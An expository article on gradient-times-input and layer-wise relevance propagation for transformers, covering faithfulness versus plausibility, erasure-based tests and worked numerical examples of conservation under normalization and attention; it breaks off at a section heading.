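# Gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and how perturbation tests measure their faithfulness

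## What attributions, self-explanations and faithfulness are

Attribution methods score how much each piece of an input text contributed to a language model's output. Gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two such methods for transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Both compute their scores in a single backward pass through the network. Researchers test the scores by removing the highest-scored words and checking how the output changes. When a model gives its own account of which words mattered, researchers also compare that account with the scores to judge whether to believe it.

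A model might label the film review "A dull story, handsomely shot" negative and, when a user asks which word decided the label, answer "dull". An attribution method applied to the same label might give its highest score to the marker that opens the input text, which the reviewer didn't write. Both results occur in practice. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that, on one set of English film reviews, "dull" was among the top eight words that human annotators picked as evidence, and among the top eight for each of the four language models they tested. They also found that attribution methods often give these markers the highest scores.

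The natural way to test which account is right is to delete "dull" and run the model again. How useful the result is as evidence depends on how a transformer computes the label from the review and on what "right" means for an explanation.

### From tokens to a label

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Structural tokens mark format rather than content. They include the marker for the beginning of the text and, in chat models, the template tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's.

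The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Brandl and Eberle's study, this vector has 4,096 entries. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that is updated by a series of blocks (32 in that model). Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the original embedding remains a term in the sum through the last block.

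Inside a block, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. For attention, the model computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ compares its query with the key of each position $j$, turns the results into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and collects the values in those proportions:

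$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The left-hand formula is the softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, it turns the scores 3 and 1 into 0.88 and 0.12. A token can therefore influence a later position through its value, which is the content passed on, and through its key, which helps set how much of that content is passed on. Only some variants of LRP assign credit for the key's influence.

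Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. The original form subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Many recent models skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square instead. The divisor depends on every entry, so changing one entry also alters the others in the output. This complicates any method that assigns credit to each entry separately.

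In the models considered here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the answer comes from the last position, which can attend to the whole review. A final matrix turns the vector at that position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "negative" has a logit of 3 and "positive" a logit of 1. The difference is 2 in favor of "negative", and a softmax over just those two words gives "negative" a probability of 0.88 and "positive" 0.12.

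This computation from tokens to logits is the forward pass. A backward pass starts from one chosen number, such as the logit of "negative", and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every entry of every embedding. Developers use backward passes in training to adjust the model's weights. Attribution leaves the weights fixed and needs only the derivatives at the input, or quantities that take their place.

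### Scores from the network, words from the model

An attribution is a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each input token, in which $a_i$ gives the contribution of token $i$ to one chosen output. Gradient-times-input multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the derivative of the output with respect to that entry, then sums the products. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers under set rules. The scores depend on which output is chosen. A token that raises the logits of "negative" and "positive" by the same amount can score high when the output is the logit of "negative", but should score zero when the output is the difference between the two logits. A marker at the start of the input that has a large score may be such a token.

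Each set of attention weights describes only how positions draw on one another at one point in the network, so using attention as an attribution requires deciding how to combine many sets. A single run of Gemma 7B produces 28 × 16 matrices of attention weights, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024). Gradient-times-input and LRP avoid that decision but require access to the network's internals. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) could not compute gradients for ChatGPT, a closed model, so they used methods that remove words and record the response.

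A self-explanation is a language model's written explanation of its own answer. Randl and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a review in which the reviewer admits that the film "could be a blast" but ends with "Alas, these are only hints." The model labelled the review negative and, when asked for the most important phrase, returned the closing sentence. Brandl and Eberle asked for a label, then for a list of individual words from the review, up to a set maximum. Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT give every word a number between −1 and 1, which makes the self-explanation look like an attribution.

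An attribution is calculated on the forward pass that produced the label, whereas a self-explanation is further text generated by the model. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) therefore argues that such text is not an explanation in the usual sense, since producing it is another execution of the model. It is, but the text could still be correct. If the question follows in the same conversation, the model attends to the same vectors at the review's positions that led to the label, and it could use them. Whether it does is an empirical question, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence that self-explanations helped other models predict what the explained model would do.

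Extractive self-explanations pick words out of the input. Free-text self-explanations can use any words, so the model might write that the reviewer found the film slow and uninvolving even though neither word occurs in the review. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can test such an explanation by deleting it from the input. One test for free text instead inserts a word that changes the prediction and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The later sections compare gradient-times-input and LRP only with extractive self-explanations, which refer to the same tokens as the attributions do.

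Those comparisons use a shared format, the rationale, which is a set of input tokens offered as the evidence for an answer. A person can produce one by underlining words, and a model can produce one by listing them. A researcher can also get one from an attribution method by keeping only a chosen number of the top-ranked tokens and discarding their scores. Lists from people or models usually have no scores, and often no order.

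### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because the highlighted content words look more convincing, which leads them to the correct answers. But the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers, because the words and punctuation are chosen at random.

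Agreement with human annotators therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided gold labels, because a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels introduce assumptions about what the model should have done.

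In the film review, almost any reader would accept "dull" as the reason for the label. That is weak evidence that the word drove the label, because people tend to give such reasons and a model trained on human writing could name "dull" either way. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the way developers train current models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. No reader would accept the opening marker as a reason, but it may still have had a large effect on the computation.

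Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing explanations with rationales collected from people. They have no such reference for faithfulness, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives this as the reason it is hard to measure. Closed models add to the difficulty by hiding their internals, but the problem remains with open-weight models. Anyone can inspect every number in an open-weight model's forward pass, yet none of those numbers directly measures how much a word mattered. Researchers first have to define what mattering means, and different definitions give different answers.

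Researchers can construct a reference to check attributions against. Huang and colleagues describe studies that alter a dataset and retrain the model so that it can reach high accuracy only by one known kind of reasoning, then check whether the attribution shows that reasoning. This is about as close to ground truth as the field gets, but retraining takes a lot of compute, and the method is tested on a model built for the purpose. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reference that is easier to obtain. Because fully faithful explanations are unavailable, it treats the top word from an attribution method as a "pseudo-ground truth" and trains models to name that word. This may be a reasonable way to improve training data, but it could not settle the dispute over "dull", because it would assume that one of the disputed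 answers is correct.

### The assumption behind removing words

Perturbation tests check an explanation by removing tokens in the order the explanation gives and recording how the output changes. They rely on the erasure assumption, which is that removing a token should change the output if the token mattered and leave it roughly the same if it didn't. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) built a general method on this assumption. The method erases words, single dimensions of word vectors or hidden units and measures the harm to the model's decision. It also detects cases where erasing something improves the decision.

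Jacovi and Goldberg say that erasure is based on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the contributions of different parts are independent of one another. They call this the linearity assumption. In a footnote, they write that it has met "justified scrutiny" and that they do not necessarily endorse it. They conclude from it only that token scores can be faithful "under certain circumstances".

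Tokens do not always affect a prediction independently. In "The story is not dull", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, while deleting "dull" leaves a fragment with hardly any opinion in it. Because the two words act together, a method that gives each token one number needs a convention for dividing their joint effect. Sun makes the same point with a fact-checking example, where the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because the evidence also contains it. Repetition can instead hide the effect of individual words. If a review calls a film both dull and boring, the label may stay the same when either word is removed, so a test that removes one word at a time could suggest that neither matters.

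Brandl and Eberle note that the model needs tokens such as the opening marker for its internal processing. If deleting the marker changes the output, erasure alone cannot show whether the marker mattered to the decision or the model was handling an input unlike any in its training data.

In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that tests of this type do not suit the self-explanations of large language models at all. They point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, that a change as small as a missing comma can alter a prediction, and that a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. Much of the variation between runs comes from random sampling of the output, which a test avoids if it reads the logits directly. Sensitivity to commas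 is a more serious objection because it means that almost any deletion has some effect, so the drop after deleting "dull" is hard to interpret until it is compared with the drop after deleting a random word. On the third point, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves allow that an unchanged prediction can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, which is what the test is meant to detect.

A more recent definition, from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way or explicitly regularized for them. The condition on the model is hard to meet. For instance, Llama 3 has no mask token, so Randl and colleagues replaced words with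 a string of hash signs and relied on the model to treat it as a blank.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so there will always be inputs on which it goes wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. For the review, we can then measure how much removing "dull" lowers the preference for "negative", how much removing the marker lowers it, and how well each account predicted the difference.

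## Computing gradient-times-input on a transformer

Gradient-times-input takes four steps: choose one number that the model computes from the text, run a backward pass from that number to the input embeddings, multiply every embedding entry by its derivative, and add up the products for each token. If $f$ is the chosen number and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, with entries $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{id}$, the attribution is

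$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}} = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$$

The backward pass stops at the embeddings because tokens are items in a fixed list, and a token such as "dull" can't be changed by a small amount. The computation is fast. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, timed it at 0.017 seconds per explanation on a sentiment classifier, compared with 0.024 seconds for the prediction itself. Published versions of the method differ mainly in which output number they explain and how they combine the products.

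### Choosing the number to explain

For the film review, the logit of "negative" was 3 and the logit of "positive" was 1. A researcher could explain the logit of 3, the difference of 2 between the logits, or the probability of 0.88 for "negative".

A single logit is a poor choice for explaining why the model preferred one label to the other. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose the opening marker contributes 4.0 to the logit of "negative" and 3.9 to the logit of "positive", while "dull" contributes 1.2 and −0.6 respectively. The marker has the highest score for "negative", but for the "negative" logit minus the "positive" logit, it scores 0.1 and "dull" scores 1.8.

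*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) brought this kind of contrast to language models. It subtracts the output of a "foil", the alternative that the model did not choose, from the target's output before taking the gradient. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives a geometric reason for the contrast. The final layer computes each logit along one direction of the last hidden vector, so only two directions affect a choice between two classes. Grammar provides clean test cases. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain the difference between the logits of two forms of a verb, such as "has" and "have". The explanation should then exclude words that only make some verb likely and keep those that determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

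Differentiation is linear, so the score for the difference equals the score for "negative" minus the score for "positive". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) defines contrastive attribution by this subtraction. Subtracting scores works for gradient-times-input, but methods that take the norm of a gradient have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

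Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, explain the probability of a class instead. With two labels, the gradient of the probability $p$ of "negative" is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla\,(z_{\text{neg}} - z_{\text{pos}})$$

where $z$ stands for a logit. At a probability of 0.88 the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.1. At a logit difference of 10, the probability is 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.000045. The model is then more certain of its label, and all its attributions are more than two thousand times smaller for the same logit gradients.

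The factor doesn't change the ranking of tokens within one review, because it multiplies every token's score equally. It matters when a researcher averages scores over many reviews, applies a fixed threshold, or computes in 16-bit arithmetic, where the smallest scores may round to zero. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) remove the final softmax and explain only logits. To explain the probability, they suggest raising the temperature, which means dividing the logits by a larger number so that the softmax does not saturate.

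Over a whole vocabulary, the gradient of a token's probability $p$ is $p$ times the difference between the gradient of its logit and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. It therefore contrasts the token with every other token, including ones that nobody would consider as an answer. With a logit difference, the researcher chooses which token to compare against.

Some answers run over several tokens. *ABLE* (2026), which represents language models by their attributions, scores each option of a multiple-choice question by its total log-probability:

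$$S = \sum_j \log P(o_j \mid q,\, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $o_j$ is the $j$-th token of the option. The result is one score for every pair of question token and option. Taking the logarithm reduces saturation but does not remove it. With two labels, the gradient of $\log p$ contains the factor $1-p$. If the preferred label has probability 0.88, its factor is 0.12, and the rejected label's factor is 0.88 with the opposite sign. As a result, only the scores for the confident answer are small.

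### From gradients to one score per token

Comparing the thousands of products with a list of words requires one number per token, so the formula above sums each token's products. Other studies take the mean, which divides the sum by $d$ and doesn't change the ranking, or the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) use both the mean and the norm, and Wu and Ong use the norm.

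Using the norm instead of the sum can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose each embedding has two entries, and the products are 6 and −4 for "dull" and 1.5 and 1.5 for "story". The sums are 2 and 3, which ranks "story" first, but the norms are 7.2 and 2.1, which ranks "dull" first. A norm is also never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. In a review with one word of praise and one complaint, both could rank at the top of the evidence for the label "negative". Readers therefore need to know how a paper combined the entries to interpret its gradient-times-input scores.

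A gradient norm leaves out the multiplication by the embedding. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the dot product as the step that converts this sensitivity into an estimate of importance. Arras and colleagues use the $L_1$ norm of the gradient or its squared $L_2$ norm because both are additive, so the scores of a word's pieces add up to a score for the word. Plain $L_2$ norms are not additive, but summed gradient-times-input scores are, which helps when a tokenizer splits "uninvolving" into pieces and the model's self-explanation lists the whole word.

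Some models, such as BERT, add a position vector to each token's embedding, so researchers also have to choose whether to multiply the gradient by the sum or by the token embedding alone. Ali and colleagues use the sum. The gradient is the same either way because the model adds the two vectors, but the product is different. This choice doesn't arise in Llama models, which encode position later, inside attention.

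### What the score estimates

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line with the same slope. Starting from the actual input and following that line until the embedding of token $i$ reaches zero gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$$

The right-hand side is the gradient-times-input score. It estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding were replaced with zeros. The method is similar to leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one token and runs the model again, but it takes less compute. LOO needs a forward pass for every token, while gradient-times-input gets all its estimates from one backward pass. The score must be the sum over entries, because the norm does not estimate the effect of any particular change to the input.

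The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the embedding, and it gets worse the more the output curves between the actual embedding and zero. Suppose "dull" alone accounts for a logit difference of 10, and the difference is linear in its embedding. For the logit difference, the method gives "dull" a score of 10, which is exactly how much the difference falls when the word is zeroed. For the probability, it gives $10 \times 0.000045$, or 0.00045, although zeroing the word would lower the probability from nearly 1 to 0.5. The score is too small because the probability curve is almost flat at the actual embedding and drops mostly nearer zero. Saturated hidden units can cause the same error inside the network, and explaining a logit instead of a probability does not fix that.

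The slope can also be unrepresentative because it changes erratically, an effect called gradient shattering that grows with the number of layers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noisy scores of gradient-times-input to this effect. They saw it clearly in image transformers, but their attributions for language models had no visible noise, so it may be a smaller problem for text. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between a baseline and the actual input, and needs a backward pass for each point. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 points. Arras and colleagues leave the method out of their comparison because the choice of baseline can change the result a great deal, and researchers can't tell which baseline is better without a known right answer.

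Even a perfect estimate would describe the effect of replacing the token's embedding with zeros, which does not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. The model may respond quite differently when a perturbation test deletes or masks the token. The score and the test can therefore disagree because of curvature or because they describe different interventions.

### Conservation and layer normalization

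Estimated effects need not sum to any particular total. Many users still want to read the scores as shares of the output, so that if the output is 2 and "dull" has a score of 1.8, "dull" accounts for nine tenths of it. This reading requires conservation, which means that the scores sum to the output and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

The two readings can conflict. If $f = uv$ with $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, gradient-times-input gives each factor a score of 6. Both scores correctly estimate the effect of removal, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole output of 6, but they can't be shares of that output because they sum to 12. Achtibat and colleagues derive the general result that the scores for a product of $N$ factors sum to $N$ times the output.

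Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions applies to this example and the failures below. If multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then the gradient-times-input scores sum to $k$ times the output. A linear layer without a bias (a learned constant added to the result) has $k = 1$, so its scores sum to the output. The same is true of the ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A product of two inputs has $k = 2$. Wu and Ong note that gradient-times-input and LRP are equivalent in networks built only of linear layers and ReLUs. Transformers contain other parts, and Ali and colleagues worked out how two of them affect the sum of the scores.

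They began by applying the formula at every layer, not only at the input. Each neuron $x_i$ then has a relevance $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the chain rule turns this into a rule for passing relevance from a layer's outputs $y_j$ back to its inputs:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Comparing the totals on the two sides of a layer shows whether that layer conserves relevance. For layer normalization with the divisor $\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$, where $\text{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the vector's entries, Ali and colleagues proved that

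$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

Developers include the constant $\varepsilon$ only to prevent division by zero, and they make it tiny. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. The remaining fraction is larger when the variance is smaller, and at a variance of 0.0001 it is one eleventh.

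This happens because normalization is scale-invariant. Doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalized vector stays the same, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. The sum of gradient-times-input scores measures how the output responds when all the entries grow in proportion, so here it is zero ($k = 0$ in Euler's theorem).

The individual scores can be nonzero, but they sum to zero. For example, the simpler form of normalization divides a vector by its root mean square. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, it turns the vector (3, 4) into one whose first entry is 0.85. If that entry is the output, the scores of the 3 and the 4 are 0.54 and −0.54. The 4 gets a negative score because it affects the output only through the divisor, and a larger divisor makes the first entry smaller. The scores are tolerable estimates of the effect of removing each input, since setting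 the 4 to zero would raise the output by 0.57 and setting the 3 to zero would lower it by 0.85.

If the 3 had come from "dull" and the 4 from the opening marker, the input scores would be 0.54 for "dull" and −0.54 for the marker. Both tokens would look important even though their scores sum to zero. In the middle of a transformer the cancellation is only partial, because the residual stream carries a copy of each vector past the normalization, and the relevance on that path does not cancel.

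BERT normalizes each token's vector before the first block, and no path bypasses this step. If a researcher uses the vectors just before it as the input, each token's gradient-times-input entries sum to nearly zero, so a ranking of tokens by these sums would mostly reflect rounding error. The researcher can avoid this by using the vectors just after the normalization, or by taking the norm of each token's entries instead of their sum, because positive and negative entries don't cancel in a norm.

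### The covariance term in attention

An attention output is a sum of values multiplied by attention weights, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens. In an example with two tokens whose values are single numbers, attention logits (the softmax inputs) of 1.386 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the values are 2 and 5, the output to explain is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2.6$.

The derivative of the output with respect to each value is that value's attention weight. The derivative with respect to an attention logit is the token's weight times the token's value minus the output, in the form $\text{weight} \times (\text{value} - \text{output})$, because raising a logit moves the average towards that token's value. For the first logit this is $0.8 \times (2 - 2.6) = -0.48$.

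| Quantity | Size | Derivative of the output | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Second value | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| First attention logit | 1.386 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| Second attention logit | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.93 |

The values' scores add up to the full output of 2.6, and the first logit's score then lowers the total by 0.67. The negative score makes sense as an estimate of the effect of removing the logit, since setting it to zero would even out the weights and raise the output to 3.5. The actual rise is 0.9, so the linear estimate of 0.67 is about a quarter too low.

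The second logit scores zero only because its value is zero, even though raising it would increase the output as fast as raising the first would lower it. A token with a logit of zero still receives attention, in this case a fifth of the weight. Adding 10 to both logits would change neither the weights nor the output, but the two scores would become −5.5 and 4.8, which still sum to −0.67.

That sum is a covariance, the weighted average of logit times value minus the product of the two weighted averages. It is positive when attention favours tokens whose values lie above the average and negative when, as here, it favours those below. Ali and colleagues proved the general statement for a whole attention head:

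$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(s_i, v)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, $s_i$ is the list of position $i$'s attention logits for the other tokens, and $v$ stands for their values. The 2 appears because each attention logit is the product of a query and a key, and gradient-times-input gives each factor the logit's full attribution. In the example, the query and the key each receive −0.67, so the total falls from 1.93 to 1.27.

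Ali and colleagues state the proposition under the centering assumption that the attention logits and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights at every position. Real attention heads have no reason to satisfy this, and the example does not, since its averages are 1.11 and 2.6. However, the assumption is unnecessary. In their appendix, they derive the equation without it, as two extra terms that each already equal the covariance. Conservation does require the covariance terms to vanish or cancel, which is unlikely when the logits and the values come from the same tokens.

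Ali and colleagues also checked whole models, comparing the sum of the input scores with the output for each example. They used a sentiment classifier for film-review sentences and a transformer that recognizes handwritten digits from image patches. The sums of gradient-times-input tracked the output poorly, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. The sums came much closer to the output when Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants in the backward pass, which turns gradient-times-input into a form of LRP.

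## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation on a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the chosen output number as relevance and divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then among the neurons below them, and so on down to the embeddings. A token's attribution is the sum of the relevance assigned to its embedding entries, as in gradient-times-input. The method dates from 2015, and Arras and colleagues trace it from convolutional networks for images through recurrent networks to transformers. Linear layers and ReLUs need few rules. Transformers also multiply neurons by each other, divide by norms and apply softmaxes, and researchers disagree about how relevance should pass through some of these steps. Two LRP implementations can therefore rank the words of the same review differently.

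### The general rule

Most of the rules below follow one recipe. At the current input, write every output $y_j$ of a layer as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant:

$$y_j = \sum_i c_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

Then give each input a share of the output's relevance in proportion to its term in that sum:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{c_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

The rules differ in the coefficients $c_{ji}$. Using the derivatives $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ as coefficients gives the layer-by-layer form of gradient-times-input. Achtibat and colleagues derive their coefficients from a Taylor expansion of each layer, choosing the expansion point separately for each type of layer.

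Adding up the shares shows when a layer conserves relevance:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{y_j}\right) R(y_j)$$

If all the constants are zero, the two totals are equal. Otherwise, each constant absorbs the fraction $b_j/y_j$ of its output's relevance. The original version of LRP counted a constant as an extra neuron with an activation of 1, so its relevance stayed in the total but still didn't reach any token.

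Dividing relevance by activation shows how close the recipe is to an ordinary backward pass. With $g(y_j) = R(y_j)/y_j$, the rule becomes

$$g(x_i) = \sum_j c_{ji}\,g(y_j)$$

This is the chain rule with the coefficients in place of the derivatives. The relevance at the output equals the output value, so $g$ is 1 there, as it is at the start of a backward pass. A researcher can therefore compute these forms of LRP by replacing some of the derivatives in a backward pass with the coefficients and multiplying the result by the embeddings.

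### Linear layers, activation functions and normalization

In a linear layer, the 0-rule uses the weights as the coefficients and the bias as the constant. Suppose a neuron receives 6 from one input and −2 from another and has a bias of 1, so its output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is 10, the inputs get 12 and −4, and the bias absorbs 2. The first input gets more than 10 because the second input's contribution is negative.

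The ε-rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as $y_j$, to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This also absorbs some relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an output of 0.001 loses half of its relevance, while an output of 5 loses one part in 5,000. Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule for all linear layers in language models.

For vision transformers they switch to the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. Without the bias, the contributions of 6 and −2 give shares of 1.5 and −0.5 under the 0-rule. With $\gamma = 1$ the positive contribution counts double, so the shares become 12/10 and −2/10. As $\gamma$ grows, the shares approach 1 and 0, and the negative contribution disappears from the explanation. $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

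The additions in the residual stream are also linear. If an entry of the stream is 5 and a block adds −3, the result is 2. A relevance of 2 then splits into 5 for the old entry and −3 for the update.

An activation function has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the relevance on unchanged. Gradient-times-input does the same for a ReLU, but not for the smoother functions in current models. Llama models use SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.73 and the derivative is 0.93, so gradient-times-input gives the input 27% more relevance than the output had. At $z = -1$ the output is −0.27, but the input gets only −0.07. Treating the sigmoid as a constant when computing the gradient removes both errors, because the gradient times $z$ is then exactly the output.

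According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP code for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, used plain gradients in the feed-forward layers instead of the identity rule. Arras and colleagues date the first implementation for a complete transformer to 2023. A score from a 2022 paper may therefore differ from one computed with a current library, even if both are described as using the same attention rule.

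Layer normalization needs its own rule because the plain gradient loses nearly all the relevance. The LN-rule of Ali and colleagues treats the divisor as a constant. The remaining steps (subtracting the mean, multiplying by a fixed number and applying the learned scale) are linear, and the 0-rule covers them all. In the simpler root-mean-square normalization, each output then depends on a single input, so the LN-rule amounts to the identity rule. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), the LN-rule assigns the whole output of 0.85 to the 3 and nothing to the 4.

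That restores conservation, but the score of zero hides the fact that setting the 4 to zero would still raise the output. Ali and colleagues justify the rule by conservation and by better results in their tests. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by expanding the normalization around zero instead of around the actual input and spreading any constant evenly over the inputs. This fits the rule into their theory, though a different expansion point would have led to a different rule.

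Under the LN-rule, versions of layer normalization that subtract the mean conserve relevance but can still inflate individual scores. For example, normalizing (3, 4) this way gives (−1, 1). If the first entry is the output, the rule assigns a score of 3 to the first input and −4 to the second. The scores sum to the output, −1, but their magnitudes are three and four times as large.

### Attention: constant weights or equal splitting

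The AH-rule, also from Ali and colleagues, takes the attention weights as constant coefficients. For an output $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, each value receives

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,v_j}{y_i}\,R(y_i)$$

and the queries and keys receive nothing. LRP with this rule is also known as CP-LRP. The idea predates transformers: Arras and colleagues point out that researchers had used the same treatment of products, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, in recurrent networks.

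AttnLRP, the variant of Achtibat and colleagues, gives credit to the attention weights too. It needs two further rules. The half-rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so that a weight and its value each get half. The softmax rule then passes the weights' relevance to the attention logits $s$:

$$R(s_j) = s_j\left(R(A_j) - A_j \sum_m R(A_m)\right)$$

Here $A_j$ is the weight that the softmax computed from $s_j$. Arras and colleagues note that this rule is the same as applying gradient-times-input to the softmax layer. Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so the half-rule applies again and gives half of the logit's relevance to the query and half to the key.

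The two-token example from the previous section has logits of 1.386 and 0, attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, values of 2 and 5, and an output of 2.6. The AH-rule assigns relevance of 1.6 and 1.0 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 0.8 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. The weights' relevance sums to 1.3, so the softmax rule gives the first logit a relevance of $1.386 \times (0.8 - 0.8 \times 1.3)$, which is −0.33.

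| Quantity | Gradient-times-input | AH-rule | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Second value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First attention logit | −0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Second attention logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | 1.93 | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| Absorbed by constants in the softmax | – | 0 | 1.63 |

The constants in the last row come from the Taylor expansion. At the actual logits, the expansion splits the first weight, 0.8, into a logit-dependent term of 0.22 and a constant of 0.58. It splits the second weight, 0.2, into a logit-dependent term of −0.22 and a constant of 0.42. The first constant absorbs 0.58/0.8 of the first weight's relevance of 0.8, or 0.58. The second absorbs 0.42/0.2 of the second weight's relevance of 0.5, or 1.05. Together they absorb 1.63, more than the weights' total relevance of 1.3, which leaves the logits with −0.33.

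Achtibat and colleagues consider this loss legitimate because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. With two logits of zero, each token would still get half of the attention, and none of that should be attributed to either logit. Normalization and multiplication give zero for an input of zero, so Achtibat and colleagues handle these operations without a constant.

Earlier adaptations of LRP conserved relevance at the softmax by either applying the identity rule or spreading the constant's share evenly over the logits. Both variants can give a nonzero score to a logit that equals zero. Under the identity rule, the second logit in the example would get 0.5. The next step divides that relevance by the logit, which is zero, so with $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ added to the denominator, the ratio is 500,000. On one question about a Wikipedia article, scores from these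 two variants reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and the AH-rule stayed between −4 and 4.

### The case for each attention rule

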